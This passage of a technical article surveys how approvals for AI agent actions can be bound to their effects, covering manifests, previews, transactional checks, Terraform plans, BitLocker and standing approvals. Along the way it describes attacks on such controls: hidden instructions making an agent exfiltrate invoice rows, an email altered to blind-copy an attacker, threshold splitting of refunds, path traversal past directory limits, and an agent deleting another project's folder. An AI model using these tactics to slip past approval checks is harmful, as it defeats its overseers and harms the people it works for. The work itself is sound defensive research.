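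In a simpler test, Shu applied ten kinds of change to every proposed action, and BSC-R rejected all of them. Shu acknowledges that this shows only that the check responds to changes in the fields it covers. Shu also discarded a first version of the larger test because its reasoning was circular.

A harder test used 3,460 scenarios that Zheng and Yang wrote for their own system, CONTINUITY. BSC-R allowed all 700 harmless actions and stopped all 1,200 invalid actions that broke a condition it represented. The 1,200 exclude replays, which it handled correctly in a separate set. But across the full set of 2,560 attacks, 25% of the invalid effects went through, mostly because they involved conditions that BSC-R didn't represent, such as where data came from and who signed an earlier step. CONTINUITY let none through, but its designers also wrote the scenarios. Two simpler checks let through 44.5%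 and 93.8%. Santos-Grueiro points out that the first, a reimplementation, used a different policy and final service.

BSC-R doesn't check whether an action was a good idea. With or without BSC-R, agents in AgentDojo completed 80.6% of their tasks and attackers succeeded in 1.6% of cases. A stricter system reduced successful attacks to 0.1%, but agents completed only 69.4% of their tasks. A model trained to decide which actions to allow refused every action.

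The check is fast enough to run before every action. Its median time was about 0.09 milliseconds in one test and 21 milliseconds in another that also kept a permanent record of used authorisations. Shu's paper is a single-author preprint and it tests artificial changes, so the results are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how often it would fail in a real company.

### Time, reversals and software updates

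No manifest lists every premise, so an expiry time helps limit the risk from the ones it omits. Suppose something consequential outside the manifest changes about once a month. An approval that the executor uses within ten minutes has about a 0.02% chance of being affected, while one that waits a week has about a 21% chance. Sankar and colleagues set a ten-minute limit on confirmations of sensitive actions in one of their tests. Each confirmation works once and only for the state the user saw.

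The reviewer and the executor should have separate deadlines. If they shared one, and a reviewer approved a command with two seconds left but the command took three seconds to start, it would miss the deadline even though the reviewer had answered in time. OpenClaw therefore keeps a decision valid for a further period while it hands the command over. However, a late approval can't restart an agent's run that has ended.

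A value may also change and then change back. A digest of `deploy.sh` matches again if the agent edits the script and then restores it, which is fine because the same script will run. But if someone publishes a make-up quiz and then withdraws it before the approved publication, students may have seen the questions even though the quiz is unpublished again. The condition should be that nobody has ever published the quiz. If the record keeps no history, a version counter that only goes up can test this.

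OpenClaw applies a stricter rule to scheduled jobs. A substantial edit to a job cancels its saved approval, even if a later edit restores the original. Pausing and restarting the job doesn't cancel the approval.

Files that an action will replace also need a check, since the reviewer agreed to lose only the content present at approval. Recording that content's digest in the manifest protects anything a colleague adds before execution. If the action is meant to create a new file, the manifest can require that no file with that name exists.

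Software updates can change what a call does without changing the call. A new release of the refund tool might start charging the company a fee. If an outside service lets callers request a particular version, the executor can pin that version. Otherwise, the manifest can include the version number that the service reports, although this will cause refusals if the number changes with every minor fix.

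For the billing deployment, the manifest now needs one more field:

```
{ "program": "/bin/bash",
  "script": "/srv/deploy/deploy.sh",
  "script_sha256": "9f1c...",
  "options": { "service": "billing", "env": "prod",
               "image": "billing@sha256:41ab..." },
  "cwd": "/srv/deploy",
  "env": { "DEPLOY_CLUSTER": "prod-eu" },
  "cluster_id": "c-71f0",
  "require": { "running_version": ">=4.0 <4.2" },
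  "executor_settings": 7 }
```

The remaining premises are the same for every deployment, so the executor can test them without a field in each manifest.

| Premise | In the hash | What the executor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version now running | the permitted range | the cluster's current version is within it |
| Company policy | nothing | current policy allows this action with this approval |
| The approval | nothing | nobody has withdrawn or used it |
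| Time | nothing | the approval has not expired |

A colleague could still install another version after the executor's check. The executor can prevent this by holding a deployment lock on the cluster from the check until the script finishes, if everyone who deploys there uses the same lock.

### What BitLocker seals and what it leaves out

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, has had to make similar choices for many years. It can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that protects an encryption key and releases it only under set conditions. As the computer starts, software measures each component by hashing it and adding the result to one of the chip's registers. Software can't give a register any value it likes. It can only extend the register:

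new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. The final value depends on every measurement and their order. BitLocker seals the disk's key to selected registers. If any of them differs at the next start, the chip withholds the key and the owner has to enter a recovery key. A harmless update can also change a register, causing a spurious mismatch and a recovery prompt.

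BitLocker's default choice of registers depends on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that lets only trusted, signed programs start the computer. According to SCRT's *A Deep Dive into TPM-based BitLocker Drive Encryption* (2023), the defaults are registers 7 and 11 when Secure Boot is on, and registers 0, 2, 4 and 11 otherwise. Register 0 holds a measurement of the firmware, register 2 of drivers on expansion cards, and register 4 of the program that starts Windows. Register 7 records whether Secure Boot is on and which certificates were used to verify the programs that ran. Microsoft's boot program uses register 11 to stop later programs from obtaining the key, according to the security company Neodyme.

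A firmware update changes register 0 but usually not register 7, so an answer on Microsoft's support forum describes registers 7 and 11 as the more resilient choice. Microsoft's *Prompted for BitLocker recovery key after installing updates to Surface UEFI* says that Surface computers may ask for the recovery key or restart repeatedly after a firmware update if Secure Boot is off or an administrator has chosen the registers.

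The narrower default can miss some changes, however. An old boot program with a known flaw and its replacement may both have valid signatures from the same certificate. Register 7 can then have the same value for both programs, while register 4 would differ. Publisher rules in App Control have the same weakness unless they require a minimum version.

Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs* says that some computers can't use the narrower default, including those whose expansion cards load their own drivers at startup. The company says the wider selection is still secure, but owners of these computers can expect more prompts after updates.

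BitLocker also checks individual boot settings, and administrators can change which ones. Microsoft's *Boot Configuration Data settings and BitLocker* advises including a setting if leaving it out seems risky, and excluding it if harmless changes keep triggering recovery. An older edition, *BCD Settings and BitLocker*, adds that Secure Boot can correct some settings during startup without a prompt. Similarly, an executor can set `PATH` itself instead of refusing to run because the value has changed.

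Owners can suspend BitLocker before a planned change. Whether a change requires this depends on what BitLocker measures. According to Microsoft, manual updates to the Secure Boot databases require it only if BitLocker relies on Secure Boot, whereas some firmware updates require it only if BitLocker doesn't rely on Secure Boot. BitLocker compares the boot settings at later starts with those in place when protection resumed. An executor shouldn't similarly accept a new state while an approval is pending, because it would be approving the change on the reviewer's behalf.

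Unexpected BitLocker recovery prompts still occur. Dell's *System Triggers a BitLocker Recovery After Updating the BIOS to Version 1.2.0* describes a firmware update that could cause one when Windows Update installed it, but not when the owner used Dell's own software. Brinkmann's *Microsoft confirms yet another BitLocker Recovery Screen issue in Windows 11* (2026) reports that a Windows update in April 2026 caused prompts on a limited number of computers. Microsoft attributed them to a BitLocker policy that it doesn't recommend.

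Microsoft describes Surface computers that can't start after a TPM or firmware update, even when the owner enters the correct recovery password. Removing the TPM protection from the startup drive fixes this, but the computer then starts without checking any of the TPM's registers.

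## Binding a previewed effect instead of the call

Some actions depend on more facts than a manifest can usefully list. Suppose an agent at the billing company proposes to clear out old draft invoices:

```
DELETE FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'draft' AND created < now() - interval '90 days'
```

Which invoices this call deletes depends on the current time and on the status and date of every invoice in the table. A version number for the whole table would change with each new invoice. But the reviewer mainly wants to know which invoices will disappear, and trusted software can find out by running the same condition as a search, which returns 12 invoices.

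A preview, or dry run, shows what an action would do without doing it. The reviewer approves the listed effects instead of the call. Just before running the action, the executor previews it again and goes ahead only if the new effects lie within the approved ones.

### The containment check

Let P₀ be the list of effects that the reviewer approved and P₁ the list from the second preview. The containment check passes if every effect in P₁ is also in P₀:

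P₁ ⊆ P₀

The approval hash covers P₀, sorted into a fixed order. The executor hashes the stored copy of P₀ to confirm that nobody has altered it, then looks up each item of P₁ in that copy. It doesn't compare a hash of P₁ with the approval hash, because the two lists may legitimately differ.

By the time the deletion runs, a colleague may have sent one of the 12 drafts to a customer, leaving 11, or another draft may have passed 90 days, making 13. Or someone may have cleared the original 12 by hand while 12 others passed 90 days.

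| Rows that now match | Hash of the query | Limit of 12 rows | Exactly the approved rows | Containment check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of the approved 12 | runs | runs | refuses | runs |
| The approved 12 and one more | runs | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| 12 different rows | runs | runs | refuses | refuses |

The executor can often also avoid the refusals by adding the approved identifiers to the query as a condition. It then deletes 11 rows in the first case, 12 in the second and none in the third. The original condition has to stay, because deleting by identifier alone would also remove the invoice that the colleague has since sent.

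The check can catch only changes that show up in the description of each effect. If an item says "delete invoice 4471", the check passes even if a colleague has spent an hour improving that draft since the approval. Adding a digest of each row's content would catch this, but it would also block the deletion if a nightly job had updated a timestamp. The designer still has to choose which details of each effect to include, just as they would for a call.

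A shorter list of effects isn't always safer. If the approved action copies invoices to an archive and then deletes them, a second preview that contains only the deletions passes the check. Effects that make sense only together should count as one item. The software should also count repeated effects, because if it discards duplicates, two identical £60 refunds look like one.

### EffectGuard's tests

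Qi Zhang built this sequence into a program called EffectGuard and described it in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Zhang uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call whose effect changes after approval, for instance because an alias now includes more people or a query returns different rows.

The tests used four controlled, artificial domains in which actions change stored data, and four tool interface designs. Language models generated 1,377 valid proposals. When the approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, unsafe broadened effects went through in 7.8% of proposals. EffectGuard let none through and blocked no harmless cases.

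Zhang also tested two alternatives. Snapshot locking, which requires the underlying data to be the same as at approval, was equally safe but blocked harmless cases where the effect had not broadened. Binding resolved arguments, such as a list's members instead of its name, worked well where possible but applied to only 49.0% of cases. It also let some unsafe effects through when a default filled in a value or a reference led to something that could change. For example, an approval to send template 14 to a resolved address doesn't fix the template's text.

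Tools that accept a reference and resolve it later created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than tools that act on concrete values. A company that writes its own tools can therefore reduce the problem by designing the tools to take identifiers instead of queries and nicknames, even before it builds any previews.

In a controlled domain, the researcher knows exactly what each action did and what changed beforehand, which is rarely true in a working company. The tests are good evidence that approving arguments leaves this gap and that a containment check closes it when the preview is complete. They don't show how often stale consent happens in practice, because the 7.8% depends on how the test changed the data between approval and execution. EffectGuard's perfect score is also partly due to the scoring, which treats broadened effects as unsafe, because broadening is what EffectGuard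 checks for. A real reviewer might accept a thirteenth old draft, or object to an action that had lost half its effects.

### Terraform's saved plans

Companies that manage servers and networks with HashiCorp's Terraform already approve previews. An engineer describes the desired infrastructure in configuration files. Terraform compares these files with its state, a record of what it has set up, and lists the changes it would make. The engineer can save this list as a plan file, have someone review it, and then apply it.

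HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* explains that the plan file contains a full copy of the configuration, the state and the input variables, so later edits to the configuration files don't affect it. Terraform won't apply the plan if anyone has upgraded Terraform or its plugins since the plan was created. It doesn't check whether the credentials used to apply the plan are for the same account as those used to create it, so engineers have to check that themselves.

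A plan becomes stale when the state changes. A contributor, apparentlymart, explained the test in a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum. Each saved version of the state has a serial number that goes up with every new version, and a "lineage" that identifies the series it belongs to. The plan records both, and they must exactly match the latest state's when someone applies the plan.

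Unrelated changes therefore make a plan stale if they alter the same state. A plan to resize the billing database fails if a colleague has changed an unconnected web server recorded in that state. It can fail even when no infrastructure has changed. According to a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a plan also goes stale after commands that edit only Terraform's records, such as one that removes a resource from them. A run with nothing to change shouldn't make a plan stale, because Terraform then saves no new version of the state. But kansberry reported stale plans after such runs, and the thread ends without an explanation.

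This is snapshot locking, and it makes plans go stale more often when each state covers more infrastructure. Suppose one state holds all of a company's infrastructure, and engineers apply four changes to it at random times in an eight-hour day. A plan that waits two hours for approval has about a 63% chance of going stale (1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63). If the company divides the infrastructure into ten states that change equally often, the chance falls to about 10%.

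HashiCorp advises having only one plan outstanding at a time, since applying one invalidates all the others made against the same state. HashiCorp's *Run modes and options* says that HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, automatically discards a saved plan once another run changes the state, and may discard one that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

The serial number can also miss relevant changes. If someone resizes a server by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, Terraform saves no new state, so it doesn't treat the plan as stale. Terraform looks for such changes when it reads the current infrastructure, but its design document *Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* calls this a best-effort operation. For example, some services never reveal the current value of a setting.

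While applying a plan, Terraform makes a second check that resembles containment. The first plan marks a value, such as a new server's address, as unknown if it depends on something that doesn't exist yet. Terraform plans each change again during the run, when it can fill in these values. Values stated in the first plan must stay the same, but an unknown value may become anything of the right type. A reviewer who approves a setting shown as "known after apply" has accepted any text there, so an approval system should restrict important unknown values to a range or pattern.

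The preview can also list too much. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* shows a plan with two changes, only one of which happens. The second resource depended on data that Terraform had to read again during the run, and the data had not changed. A containment check would rightly accept this, though the reviewer has examined a change that never happened. According to IBM's support pages, since version 1.2.0 Terraform reports changes made outside Terraform only if they relate directly to something the run would modify, because the full list was excessive for large configurations.

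Some Terraform previews don't restrict the later run. HCP Terraform also offers speculative plans, which can't be applied. To make the changes a speculative plan shows, an engineer has to start a new run, and HashiCorp warns that this run may make changes nobody reviewed if the infrastructure has changed since the plan.

### Tools that can't preview their effects

Many tools have no preview, but trusted software can still describe the effect that a call requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an email that a compromised agent had changed to blind-copy an attacker. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them allowed the email when they read the agent's own description, and all refused it when trusted software had written the description from the call. Such a description leaves out indirect effects, such as a mail rule forwarding the message to someone else.

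Another substitute is to predict the effects from declarations and general knowledge of the command. A prediction can be wrong, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues say that missing evidence must never lead to automatic approval.

For shell commands, running the command in a disposable copy of the workspace gives better information than either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container while recording its system calls, and holds back the output. A language model acting as the approver reads a short report of the effects. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the result the run already produced. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

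In Wu and colleagues' example, `make clean && make` deletes only build files in one workspace, but in another it also deletes the source code and its history. They tested this problem with 102 tasks in which an ordinary request called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a matching version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of their harmless twins. Each of the six existing systems in the comparison allowed harm in at least 35.3% of the dangerous tasks. Approvers that saw only text tended to block both a dangerous task and its harmless twin, or neither. Giving the approver predicted effects reduced harm but not false blocking, while giving it observed effects reduced both. Each system ran each task only once, and the hidden tools all did the same two kinds of damage,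 so the size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages.

### Previews that differ from the real run

A preview and a later run can differ even if nothing outside the program changes. The program may choose a server at random, or a bug may make it behave differently in preview mode. If the program produces its own preview, anyone who can edit the program can also falsify the preview.

For the billing deployment, the company could add a preview mode to `deploy.sh` that lists the build it would install, the cluster, and any database changes. After a rollback to 3.9, the second preview would include a database conversion that the reviewer never approved, so the deployment would stop even without a minimum for the running version. But the agent could rewrite the preview mode along with the rest of the script, so the manifest must still contain the script's digest.

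The preview must also keep the condition on the running version. If it contains only "install 4.2", an accidental downgrade from 4.3 passes the containment check. If it contains "replace 4.1 with 4.2", a harmless update to 4.1.1 stops the deployment. For a command with a few known dependencies, binding them directly is less work than writing and securing a preview. Previews are more useful for bulk operations like the invoice deletion, where it is easy to list the effects but hard to list their causes.

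Caper avoids any difference between preview and run because the command runs only once. This works best when the approver answers within seconds. If a human approver took an hour, the agent would have to wait or continue from a state that the approver might still discard.

### Closing the gap before the change is final

If the executor previews the invoice deletion, checks the list and then starts the deletion, another draft can become old enough to delete after the preview but before the deletion starts. If one draft reaches that age each hour and the gap is two seconds, the chance of this is about 0.06% (2 ÷ 3,600). An attacker who can choose when to change the data may make a mismatch much more likely.

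With a database, the executor can remove this gap by using the deletion itself as the second preview. It opens a transaction, runs the deletion, and has the database return the identifiers of the deleted rows. It commits the transaction if they are all on the approved list and rolls it back otherwise.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method in a system called EffectMatch. In its example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The agent's command does this, but a trigger (a rule stored in the database that runs automatically) also adds a notification. Checking the command's text or rereading the invoice would miss the addition. EffectMatch records every write inside the open transaction, including those from triggers. It finds one more write than the application approved, so it rolls back both the invoice change and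 the notification.

EffectMatch requires the actual changes to equal the approved ones, so it also refuses when a change is missing. On three database tasks, the team introduced an extra write, a missing row or an altered value without changing the submitted command. EffectMatch refused all 27 faulty runs, while a checker that read only the command accepted them all.

A test on twelve business tasks compared EffectMatch with a simpler system that cancelled the work whenever a tool reported an error. Of the 36 runs that repeated a call, 9 ended in the wrong state and 27 still reached the approved one. EffectMatch classified all 36 correctly. The simpler system accepted all 9 wrong results and cancelled 12 of the correct ones.

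The team wrote the approved outcomes for these fifteen tasks by hand, so the tests show that the comparison works with a correct list, but not how well a reviewer could produce or check one. EffectMatch also locks the tables it watches from before the first reading until the commit. If it held those locks while waiting for a person's approval, nobody at the billing company could edit an invoice, so an executor should open the transaction only after the approval.

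### Effects outside the previewed system

Rolling back a database command doesn't undo its effects outside the database. If a trigger on the invoice table makes a mail server notify the customer, a trial run of the deletion could send the email even though the rollback restores the invoices. EffectMatch therefore starts a database command only if it can observe or block every way the command could make a lasting change.

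Caper disconnects the container from the network for the same reason. It still reports each attempted connection, its destination and the files the program had read, so the approver can see that a supposed dependency check tried to send data out after reading a file of passwords. But a command that needs a remote service, such as the billing deployment, fails in the preview.

Remote services differ in how much control they allow. EffectMatch's developers divide them according to what the system can do about a mismatch:

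| What the service permits | When the check happens | What follows a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the change before it becomes final, such as a draft that needs publishing | before the change | the system discards it |
| Requests only through a trusted gateway, which writes them from the approved effects | partly before, partly after | the change stands, and later steps stop |
| Neither of these | mostly after | the change stands, and later steps stop |

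A payment often belongs in the second row. The gateway can guarantee that it requests a £60 payment to Anita Nair, but if the response is lost, it has no confirmation that she received the money. EffectMatch records the result as uncertain and blocks automatic retries and any step that depends on the payment.

### Harm from several permitted actions

An action can stay within its approved effects and still complete something the reviewer would have refused. Kodathala and colleagues list threshold splitting among the attacks on approval. If refunds above £100 need approval, for example, an agent can pay out £180 in three refunds of £60 without asking anyone. *Cordon* (2026) describes a wider class of actions that a system can judge only from evidence spread over earlier steps, such as a message whose text comes from a secret file.

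*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and a preview would accurately show one email with one attachment going to an approved address.

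The proposed Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen backed by a trusted record of what the agent did, including which files each new file came from. The screen shows the user's original instruction verbatim, the exact pending action, and a single statement that combines the relevant history. In this example, the statement is that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement.

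Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for 960 in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
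| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger's own contribution, measured by comparing it with the log, is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Their volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than reviewers at most companies would, which may have kept them alert.

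A system can also use the record behind the screen to block actions without involving a person. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models as agents. In 240 runs with malicious content, the agents carried out an unauthorised effect 110 times without the block and 13 times with it. With the block, the agents completed 206 of 240 harmless tasks, down from 214.

An approval hash can cover some of this history. For the email to the auditor, the manifest could list the attachment's digest and its source files, as given in the trusted record. A list of source files isn't enough, because a legitimate file of totals comes from the same raw rows as a copy of them would. The manifest also needs to record what the agent did with the rows, such as adding them up or copying them.

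This depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the recorded activity in a test with one of the agents, the share of multi-step violations the monitor detected fell from 86% to 64%. The agent also completed only 77% of its harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked every action whose history it couldn't trace. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a reviewer instead, with a statement of what is missing.

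## Approving a bounded range of actions

Suppose the billing company changes its support address, and an agent has to replace the old address in 40 email templates. The agent edits one file per call, and the path differs each time, so every call has its own hash and the reviewer has to answer the same question 40 times. Hossain and colleagues measured a median response time of about 23 seconds for a screen with the exact arguments. At that rate, the 40 answers take about 15 minutes.

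If the agent can prepare all 40 edits in advance, trusted software can list them in one manifest for a single approval. Often the agent can't, because it finds the files as it works or the work goes on for weeks. A standing approval therefore replaces some exact values with limits, such as a directory, a set of recipients, a maximum amount, a number of uses or an end date.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It finds that commercial agents tend to offer automated review by a language model as the only alternative to constant permission requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests research into reusing approvals within explicit limits, since several calls may carry out one decision the user has already made.

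### The terms of a standing approval

For the email templates, the approval could be:

```
{ "agent": "docs-agent",
  "tool": "edit_file",
  "replace": "help@oldname.example",
  "with": "support@newname.example",
  "limits": { "path_under": "/srv/billing/templates",
              "max_uses": 40,
              "expires": "2026-12-04T18:00Z" } }
```

The approval hash covers the whole record, so the agent can't widen the limits later. As with previewed effects, the executor checks that each call falls within the stored terms instead of comparing hashes.

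When an approval is limited to a directory, the executor has to resolve a path fully before checking that it is inside. Otherwise `/srv/billing/templates/../../deploy/deploy.sh` appears to be in the templates directory but leads to the deployment script. The executor also has to compare whole directory names, because a check that compares only the start of the path would accept `/srv/billing/templates-old`. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs agents, Joshi (2026) describes the same mistake with a folder called "home-evil" that passes as "home".

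Separate limits can combine in ways the reviewer didn't intend. An approval to send any of ten files to any of five people covers 50 combinations. If one of the files contains salaries and one of the people is a contractor, the approval should pair files with recipients instead of listing them separately.

A maximum amount usually applies to one call. An approval for 20 refunds of up to £60 each allows the agent to pay out up to £1,200. If the reviewer would accept only £300 altogether, the approval also needs a limit on the total.

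To enforce a limit on uses, the executor has to check and update the counter in one step, or two calls running at once can both take the last use. It also has to count each use before running the edit, because a crash after the edit could otherwise leave that use uncounted. Failed edits then count as uses too, so the reviewer may want to allow a few more than 40.

An end date matters more for a standing approval than for approval of a single action. At the rate assumed earlier, one consequential outside change a month, there is a 63% chance that at least one occurs during a month-long approval (1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63).

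### Counting the prompts for 40 edits

Suppose the agent also attempts three edits that nobody wants. On the same day, it rewrites the refund terms in one template and adds a line to `/srv/deploy/deploy.sh`. A month later, it changes the bank account number in the invoice template.

| Approval | Prompts for the 40 edits | Prompts for the unwanted edits | Unwanted edits that run without a prompt |
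|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one call at a time | 40 | 3 | none |
| The whole editing tool | 1 | 0 | all three |
| Any edit in the templates directory | 1 | 1 | the refund terms and the account number |
| The full record above | 1 | 3 | none |

The directory limit allows the wanted edits with no more prompts than the tool-wide approval, and it keeps the agent away from the deployment script. But it lets the agent change where customers send their money. The full record prevents this by requiring the old and new text to match exactly, so only the path can vary.

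That works because every edit makes the same replacement. If the agent had to reword each template, the reviewer would have to let the text vary too. Limiting edits to the directory would then be reasonable only if someone read the finished templates before customers received them.

### Which fields to free

A reviewer can safely let a field vary within a limit if they would approve every value the limit allows, including the one an attacker would choose. If several fields can vary, the reviewer must be willing to approve every combination of their allowed values. Paths in a directory that contains only data often pass this test, as do small amounts when their total is also limited.

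The tool, the account whose rights it uses, and the kind of effect should normally stay exact. Permission to edit files shouldn't extend to deleting them, for example. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of software practitioners said they were less likely to grant permission to delete files. Some of those interviewed also considered how easily they could reverse an action. These are stated preferences, but they suggest that many reviewers wouldn't expect one approval to cover both editing and deleting.

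Anything that can execute or change permissions also needs stricter treatment. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed system whose agents help scientists write and run workflows. By default, the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without asking. Writes elsewhere in the home directory require approval, because changing a shell's startup file or the agent's configuration could alter the agent's permissions. Submitting a workflow also requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. The user can then catch a bad edit before the workflow runs, if the approval request shows what has changed.

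Standing approvals need the same protection. Joshi keeps them in a file that the model can't write to in any mode, and shows the user what an approval will cover before saving it. On a phone, where the user can't read that description, "always allow" should count as approval for one use. Permission to run a command outside the sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, applies only if the command matches the approved one byte for byte. Joshi tested the storage, the description and the byte-for-byte rule only in a program Joshi built, so the tests show that these rules can work but not that they suit every product.

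For the billing deployment, the company might want a standing approval to install small fixes to version 4.2 without asking each time:

| Field | Term in the standing approval |
|---|---|
| Script and its digest, service, environment, cluster, executor's settings | exact |
| Build | any 4.2.x build that the release team has signed |
| Version now running | at least 4.2.0 and lower than the build |
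| Uses | five |
| End date | one month from now |

For each deployment, the executor resolves the chosen build to a digest, checks the signature and installs by that digest. Because the approval covers only the exact script, it will probably end early. At an average of two revisions a month, `deploy.sh` has only about a 14% chance of still matching its approved digest after a month (e^(−2) ≈ 0.14). Asking for approval again after each revision is worthwhile here, because the new script could do anything with production access.

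### Standing approvals in OpenClaw

OpenClaw offers "always allow" for several kinds of request, and the choice covers a different range in each.

| Request | What must match | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Command | the arguments and directory | over-binds varied work and leaves out configuration |
| External tool | the agent, server and tool | under-binds, because any arguments will do |
| Scheduled job | the agent, job settings, command, directory and requested environment | over-binds commands that change slightly |

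An approval that must match a command exactly is useful only when the agent repeats that command. Running the same test program on another file requires a new approval. The approval also doesn't cover some things that the arguments don't show, so an approval for `git commit -m "wip"` would still match after someone added a hook to the repository.

OpenClaw only recently started binding approvals to a directory. Approvals saved before version 2026.8.1 could match in any directory, so permission to run `rm -rf build` in one project also covered the `build` folder of another. OpenClaw no longer uses those approvals, and users have to grant them again.

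Administrators can allow a range of arguments by writing a pattern. The pattern `^safe\.py$` for `python3` permits only `python3 safe.py`. Without `^` and `$`, it would also permit `python3 unsafe.py`, because `unsafe.py` contains `safe.py`. Even a correct pattern has no effect if another entry allows `python3` with any arguments, because OpenClaw falls back to the broader entry. An auditor therefore has to read all the entries for a program together.

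According to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*, "always allow" for an external tool covers "the tool, not just the current arguments". If a reviewer permanently approves `publish_page` after seeing a harmless page, the agent can later publish any page that the tool can reach. Changed arguments never cause a spurious mismatch because the approval doesn't depend on them. Such an approval might be acceptable for a tool that only searches public documents, but it is far too broad for one that sends money.

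Withdrawing such an approval doesn't affect the current session either. OpenClaw reads these approvals when it prepares a new session, so the user has to start a new session or restart the software for the withdrawal to take effect. An administrator can require approval every time a server's tools are used, but that brings back all the prompts.

The request may also show a summary, such as the number of recipients or a payment amount. OpenClaw uses these summaries only for display, so they don't limit what the approval permits. If a payment tool offered "always allow" beside a summary of "£60 to Anita Nair", the reviewer might think they had set a £60 limit when they had approved payments of any size.

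The approval for a scheduled job is much narrower, and fails if the command, directory or environment differs by one byte. It also fails after an edit that someone has reversed, which is over-binding, since the job would do exactly what the reviewer approved. This seldom matters, because people rarely edit a job and put it back. A nightly command that includes the date is a bigger problem, because its text changes every night and the approval never matches. Using a program that works out the date itself avoids this, unless the command names a file that someone could change, in which case OpenClaw requires approval at every run anyway.

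These approvals don't expire by default. An administrator can set a lifetime in days for future approvals, and a reviewer can choose a different lifetime for a single approval. OpenClaw shows how many times the job has used each approval, which makes it easier to find approvals that are no longer needed.

Two other approvals have tighter limits on time and use. When a user chooses "always allow" for certain requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenClaw stores the exact input and directory for a limited period within that session. When administrators request some operations on scheduled jobs by chat, OpenClaw issues a permit that works once, expires after 60 seconds and is tied to a single run. Such short-lived permits wouldn't reduce the number of prompts for 40 edits with different arguments.

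### How ConLeash sets and checks a boundary

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its external tools and lets the user choose how far an approval extends. It handles each call in four steps:

1. A language model reduces the call to four properties: where the input comes from, where the output goes, whether the data is sensitive, and which effects the call has, such as reading, writing or deleting. Reading the system's password file becomes "local file, agent's context, sensitive, read".
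2. Ordinary software checks the call against any absolute rules the user has set, such as never sending files outside the project folder to external recipients. It blocks a call that breaks one, whatever the user has approved before.
3. The software compares the four properties with earlier approvals. If one approval contains all four, the call runs.
4. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers several widths, such as this file, its directory or the whole project. The user's choice becomes a new approval.

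Let i, o, s and E be the call's input, output, sensitivity and effects, and let i′, o′, s′ and E′ be what an approval allows. The third step passes if:

i ⊑ i′, o ⊑ o′, s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′

Here ⊑ means "lies within". A file lies within its directory, for example, and a directory within the local disk. Permission to read and write in a directory therefore covers reading one file there, but not deleting it. A single approval has to satisfy all four conditions, so permission to read sensitive files and permission to email public ones don't combine into permission to email sensitive files.

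Four broad properties can't distinguish two folders of the same kind, such as `/project/src` and `/project/secrets`, so ConLeash can add a path pattern to the approval. It also tracks sensitive data across calls, so an archive made from a sensitive file doesn't count as public.

The user can widen an approval gradually. After permanently approving reads of `/src/a.c` and `/src/b.c`, the user might replace the two approvals with one for `/src/`. The new approval reduces the number of prompts, but it also covers every other file in that folder, including any added later.

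Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 3,538 calls to tools from 13 servers, grouped into 984 sequences. It passed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond the approval or broke a rule. Errors added up over longer tasks. ConLeash got every decision right in 96.1% of sequences that used one server but only 82.6% of those that used several. Some of these errors were needless prompts, because the language model classified similar calls inconsistently.

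These percentages measure how well ConLeash follows its own scheme. A language model wrote the sequences, and the team derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's decision procedure, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a boundary is too wide or too narrow for what a real user wants.

A second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%). Permanent approval of a tool or server detected none. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to assess the risk of each call, stopped six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation.

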